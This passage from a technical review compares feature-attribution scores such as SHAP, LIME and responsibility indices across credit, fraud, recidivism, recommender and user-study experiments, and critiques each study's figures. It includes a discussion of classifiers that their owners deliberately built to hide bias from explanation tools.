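| SHAP and the model's own explanation | 0.213 |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 |
| SHAP and KernelSHAP | 0.44 |

Two random lists of four features out of 23 would have an average coefficient of 0.11. The scores therefore agree more than they would by chance, but usually on only one or two features out of four. A coefficient of 0.276 is hard to reconcile with Bertossi and colleagues' description of RESP as very close to the model's own explanation. For comparison, even two ways of calculating SHAP scores reached only 0.44 (last row).

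RESP gave no explanation for 101 people, because the study allowed contingency sets of at most one feature. The paper's description suggests that the averages count these people as having no overlap. If so, leaving them out would raise the agreement between RESP and SHAP from 0.263 to about 0.29.

The main weakness of the comparison is that RESP used a product distribution and SHAP used the empirical one, so the coefficient of 0.263 could reflect differences between the scores, the distributions, or both. Estimating SHAP by sampling from the product distribution would have separated these effects.

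The number of months since the last credit inquiry, excluding the past week, was the most common top feature for both RESP and the model's own explanation, but SHAP never ranked it first. Bertossi and colleagues found that good and bad outcomes were about equally common at each value of this feature, so learning it before any other feature hardly changes the expected output. Once many other features are known, the dataset contains no other matching rows, so this feature adds nothing. SHAP gives every coalition size the same total weight, so Bertossi and colleagues are mistaken when they also argue that medium-sized coalitions carry little weight.

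The paper attributes the feature's low SHAP score to the empirical distribution. KernelSHAP usually uses marginal expectations, yet it also rarely ranked the feature first, which is some evidence against this explanation. At least part of the disagreement probably comes from the scores themselves.

An external estimate of the person's credit risk was the second most common top feature for RESP but never came first in the model's own explanation. For one person, raising the estimate from 61 to 81 would have changed the prediction to "good". The model's own explanation ranked two delinquency features above it, although changing either of them alone would not have changed the prediction. That explanation measures only how much the person's present values add to the risk, not how much less other values would add, so it is a poor standard for judging the other two rankings.

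### Card fraud and the width of the ranges

The same study compared RESP and SHAP scores on the 846 card payments that a classifier had labelled as fraud. When it divided each of the 30 features into 500 ranges with equal numbers of payments, the mean Jaccard coefficient was 0.22 for RESP and SHAP and 0.08 for random lists.

The top four lists shared one or two features for 84% of the payments and none for 10.5%. RESP's top feature was among SHAP's top four for 75.4% of payments, and SHAP's top feature was among RESP's top four for 67.4%. (The main text of the paper says that 85% of the lists shared at least two features. That cannot be right, since the mean coefficient would then be at least 0.28.)

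Increasing the number of ranges from 10 to 500 barely changed the distribution of RESP's top features. With SHAP, more ranges spread first place more evenly across the features, because fewer payments matched on any value. A product distribution would avoid this problem with sparse data, which was described earlier. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using SHAP with raw data than against SHAP itself.

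### Classifiers built to hide bias

Biradar and colleagues tested the scores on classifiers designed to deceive SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on inputs near the entity and uses that model to score the features.

The classifiers follow a 2020 design by Slack and co-authors. A detector checks whether an input looks like a real person's data. If it does, the classifier uses only a sensitive feature, such as race; otherwise it uses harmless features. SHAP and LIME test a classifier mostly on artificial combinations of values, so they mostly trigger the harmless behaviour.

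One experiment used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The classifier predicted whether a defendant would get a high or low risk score. It used race for realistic inputs and two made-up features, unrelated to race, for unrealistic ones. The table shows the share of defendants for whom each feature ranked first, including ties.

| Score | Race | Unrelated feature 1 | Unrelated feature 2 |
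|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility index | 94.6% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Holler-Packel | 86.7% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Deegan-Packel | 86.7% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| SHAP | 41.6% | 25.2% | 21.5% |

The responsibility index has the best result in the first column only because of ties. The two unrelated features each came first for about 60% of defendants, so race was the sole leader for at most 38%. An auditor would often have seen race tied with two features that had no bearing on the decision. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel identify race much more clearly.

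The ties may result from the classifier's design. For about half of the defendants, the unrelated features would lead to the same label as race. Fixing race and both unrelated features then guarantees the label regardless of the detector's output. If this is the smallest sufficient set for all three features, each has a responsibility index of 1/3. Race also belongs to sets that guarantee the label by making the input look real, and the other two indices count those sets in its score.

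In a similar test, LIME never ranked race among its top three features, while the three indices ranked it first for 84.5% to 92.1% of defendants. Biradar and colleagues also used data on 1,000 German loan applicants, with gender as the sensitive feature. SHAP and LIME never ranked gender first, while the three indices did so for about 87% or more of applicants.

These results show that an owner can deliberately hide a bias from the standard SHAP software, but not how often SHAP misses a bias that nobody has tried to hide. The comparison is also uneven, because the indices were computed from a full description of the classifier and the SHAP scores were not. SHAP with conditional expectations should be harder to defeat in this way, since it averages over realistic people, but the study did not include it.

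*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) gives a small example with a similar result but no deception. SHAP and LIME both give a nonzero score to a person's family relationship, which is irrelevant to the prediction. Neither ranks education first, although it belongs to a larger share of the minimal sufficient sets than any other feature.

### Features that an applicant can change

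In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) compared SHAP with a score designed for people who have been refused credit. A feature's responsiveness is the proportion of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval. The score resembles COUNTER, but leaves out the applicant's present value and any change the applicant could not make, such as becoming younger. It also accounts for some side effects, such as the applicant getting older as their account history gets longer.

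A classifier made of many decision trees refused one applicant. Only two features could have reversed the decision on their own: monthly income and whether the applicant had several credit lines. Any change to the credit lines would have been enough. Neither was among the four features with the largest SHAP scores. Those four included credit utilisation and age, and the applicant could not change their age.

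Across their lending experiments, Cheon and colleagues found that the usual list of features with the highest SHAP scores can give applicants reasons they cannot act on. This is a serious problem for applicants who want a different result next time. The list can still be an accurate explanation of the refusal, because a bank may well refuse someone for something that person cannot change. A responsiveness score would hide such a reason, even though the applicant might need it to challenge the decision as discriminatory.

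### Boolean formulas with known answers

In September 2025, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues published a benchmark for evaluating each method against exact responsibility. They generated ten random formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables. One collection of formulas used only AND and OR, and the other also used NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For each formula, they trained a neural network until it made no mistakes and explained the network's output for every possible input. The inputs had 12 variables, so some played no part in the formula.

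The benchmark measures error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This compares two lists of shares, so scores first have to be rescaled to sum to 1. If pᵢ is feature i's share under exact responsibility, qᵢ its share under the method being tested, and mᵢ the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. It measures differences in size as well as order, so a method can rank the features correctly and still have a nonzero divergence.

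B-ReX, the method that estimates responsibility by splitting the input into parts, had the lowest error at every size. These are the results for formulas with 10 variables:

| Method | AND and OR only | With NOT and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.175 | 0.269 |
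| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

DeepLift, integrated gradients and saliency are not black-box methods. They use the network's internal calculations to estimate how its output responds to each input.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also measured how often each method's top features exactly matched the relevant ones in a few fixed formulas, and B-ReX did not always do best. For a formula that joins two XORs with AND, B-ReX succeeded 63.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for saliency, 73.4% for DeepLift and 53.6% for sampled Shapley values.

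Using responsibility as the correct answer prejudges the choice between responsibility and Shapley scores, because B-ReX tries to estimate responsibility and SHAP does not. In the original loan example, responsibility gives each of the four features a share of 1/4, while the exact SHAP shares are 13/36 each for the credit score and the balance and 5/36 each for age and purpose. The divergence between the two, using natural logarithms, is 0.026. The benchmark would count this as an error, although the SHAP scores are correct and arguably give the applicant a better ranking.

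A difference in definition cannot explain all of SHAP's poor results. If a formula is a single XOR and all inputs are equally likely, exact Shapley scores are equal in size for every variable in the formula and zero for the rest, and responsibility gives the same shares. Yet with default settings, sampled Shapley values found the right features for the XOR formula only 69.2% of the time, and KernelSHAP 2.4%. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so much of their error must come from the estimates or from the replacement values that the software used.

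The benchmark is therefore a good test for someone who has already decided to use responsibility and needs a fast estimate, but it cannot show whether responsibility is the right score to use.

### Sequences of events

In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) avoided this circularity by judging rankings by a different standard. Their classifiers predict how a process, such as a hospital stay or a loan application, will end from the events so far. Their method estimates each event's responsibility from past sequences and 100 simulated ones, which keeps the changes realistic.

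The experiments tested each ranking by adding events from the top down until every sequence in the data that shared those events had the same predicted outcome. A good ranking needs few events to reach that point. Each method was run ten times on ten sequences from each of 22 datasets, and the results were compared with those of KernelSHAP and LIME.

With a neural network classifier, KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. Of the other ten, responsibility needed fewer events on six and KernelSHAP on four. With a boosted-tree classifier, KernelSHAP needed fewer events on five of the seven datasets with the shortest sequences. Yaacov and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller than those of LIME and KernelSHAP, but their figures support this much better for LIME.

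Stability followed a similar pattern. For the neural network, KernelSHAP was more consistent across repeated runs on five datasets, and responsibility on the other five. KernelSHAP's consistency fell sharply on three datasets with more than 300 types of event, where it scored between 0.23 and 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 for responsibility. In this study, the main advantage of responsibility is that it handles large inputs better.

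### Which part of a recommender was responsible

The largest comparison so far concerns the parts of a program instead of the features of a person. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied recommender systems in which nine routes each propose up to 200 items, and a ranking model picks ten of the combined proposals to display. Someone may want to know which routes were responsible for the presence or absence of a particular item.

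With nine routes, there are only 2⁹ = 512 ways to switch them on and off. Li and colleagues ran the whole system in every configuration and calculated exact scores for 258,809 cases from data on films, beauty products and online shopping. They tried three ways of combining the proposals. In one, they treated the rule that divides places among the routes as a tenth component that could be responsible. All the scores used the same configurations, so this comparison avoids the mixture of populations in the credit-risk study.

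In every setting, more than 92% of the responsible components made no difference when switched off alone, so finding them required contingencies. In one case, the film *Mary Poppins* was missing from a user's top ten. Switching off one route that had not proposed the film changed nothing. With three other routes already off, however, switching off that route removed enough support from competing films to bring *Mary Poppins* in at sixth place. A search limited to one contingency change, as in the credit-risk study, would have found at most about a quarter of the responsible components in any setting.

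The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores followed responsibility closely on average, with rank correlations between 0.847 and 0.965. But a high correlation over all components does not ensure that the top one is right. This table shows how often the component with the largest score had any responsibility at all, in cases where at least one component did:

| Score | Item displayed | Item missing |
|---|---|---|
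| Shapley-Shubik | 96.0–100% | 25.3–60.5% |
| Banzhaf | 86.8–100% | 73.2–93.3% |

The failures for missing items occur because Li and colleagues ranked the components by the size of their Shapley scores and ignored the sign. Suppose route 1 proposes a film, and routes 2 and 3 propose competitors that together keep it out. Switching off either route 2 or route 3 lets the film in, so each has responsibility 1 for its absence. Switching off route 1 can only keep the film out, so route 1 has no responsibility. In Shapley terms, switching off route 1 scores +2/3 for preserving the absence, and switching off each of the others scores −1/3. Ranking by size therefore puts route 1 first.

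Keeping the sign would solve this problem for Shapley-Shubik. The item is missing both when every component is in its original state and when every route is off, so its signed scores sum to zero. Unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative. A negative score means that, in some configuration where the item is missing, switching off that component brings the item in, which is what responsibility requires. Ranking the most negative score first would therefore always select a responsible component.

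FunnelAudit is strong evidence that the two families of scores usually agree on the overall order when they use the same data. The striking disagreements it found about first place reflect the use of absolute values more than the Shapley formula. Loan features may also behave differently from routes, which overlap heavily by design.

### Whether people decide better

Agreement between scores would matter less if one of them clearly helped people. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley scores on 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. In 3,735 reviews, the participants judged whether cases involving payment fraud, credit, income or maternal health were a risk. They always saw the classifier's risk score. In most cases they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores, and in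 the rest they saw no explanation.

No version reliably improved accuracy. The table gives odds ratios for six of the eight versions. A ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and better odds than with the average explanation for clarity.

| How missing features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
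| Product distribution | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| All values equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Reference entity of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Reference entity of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |

Participants found the product distribution clearest, even though it ignores all correlations between features. Conditional expectations raised their confidence most but did not improve accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The worry is reasonable, but higher confidence alone does not prove that people followed wrong predictions more often.

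The study could also have missed a moderate benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy ratio with the product distribution runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. The participants were judging the cases, whereas a loan applicant wants to understand a decision that a bank has already made. Comparable tests of responsibility or of scores from minimal sufficient sets are hard to find, so nobody can yet say whether those rankings would help people more.

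The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments in which people worked with AI predictions. All three types of explanation improved people's ability to detect deception. They helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to the information people already had.

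Experts who considered the applicant's position disagreed about SHAP charts. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, some participants found the charts uninformative or too difficult, and two thought they might mislead. Others thought customers could at least use the charts to see where to inquire further, and could contest a decision without fully understanding the explanation.
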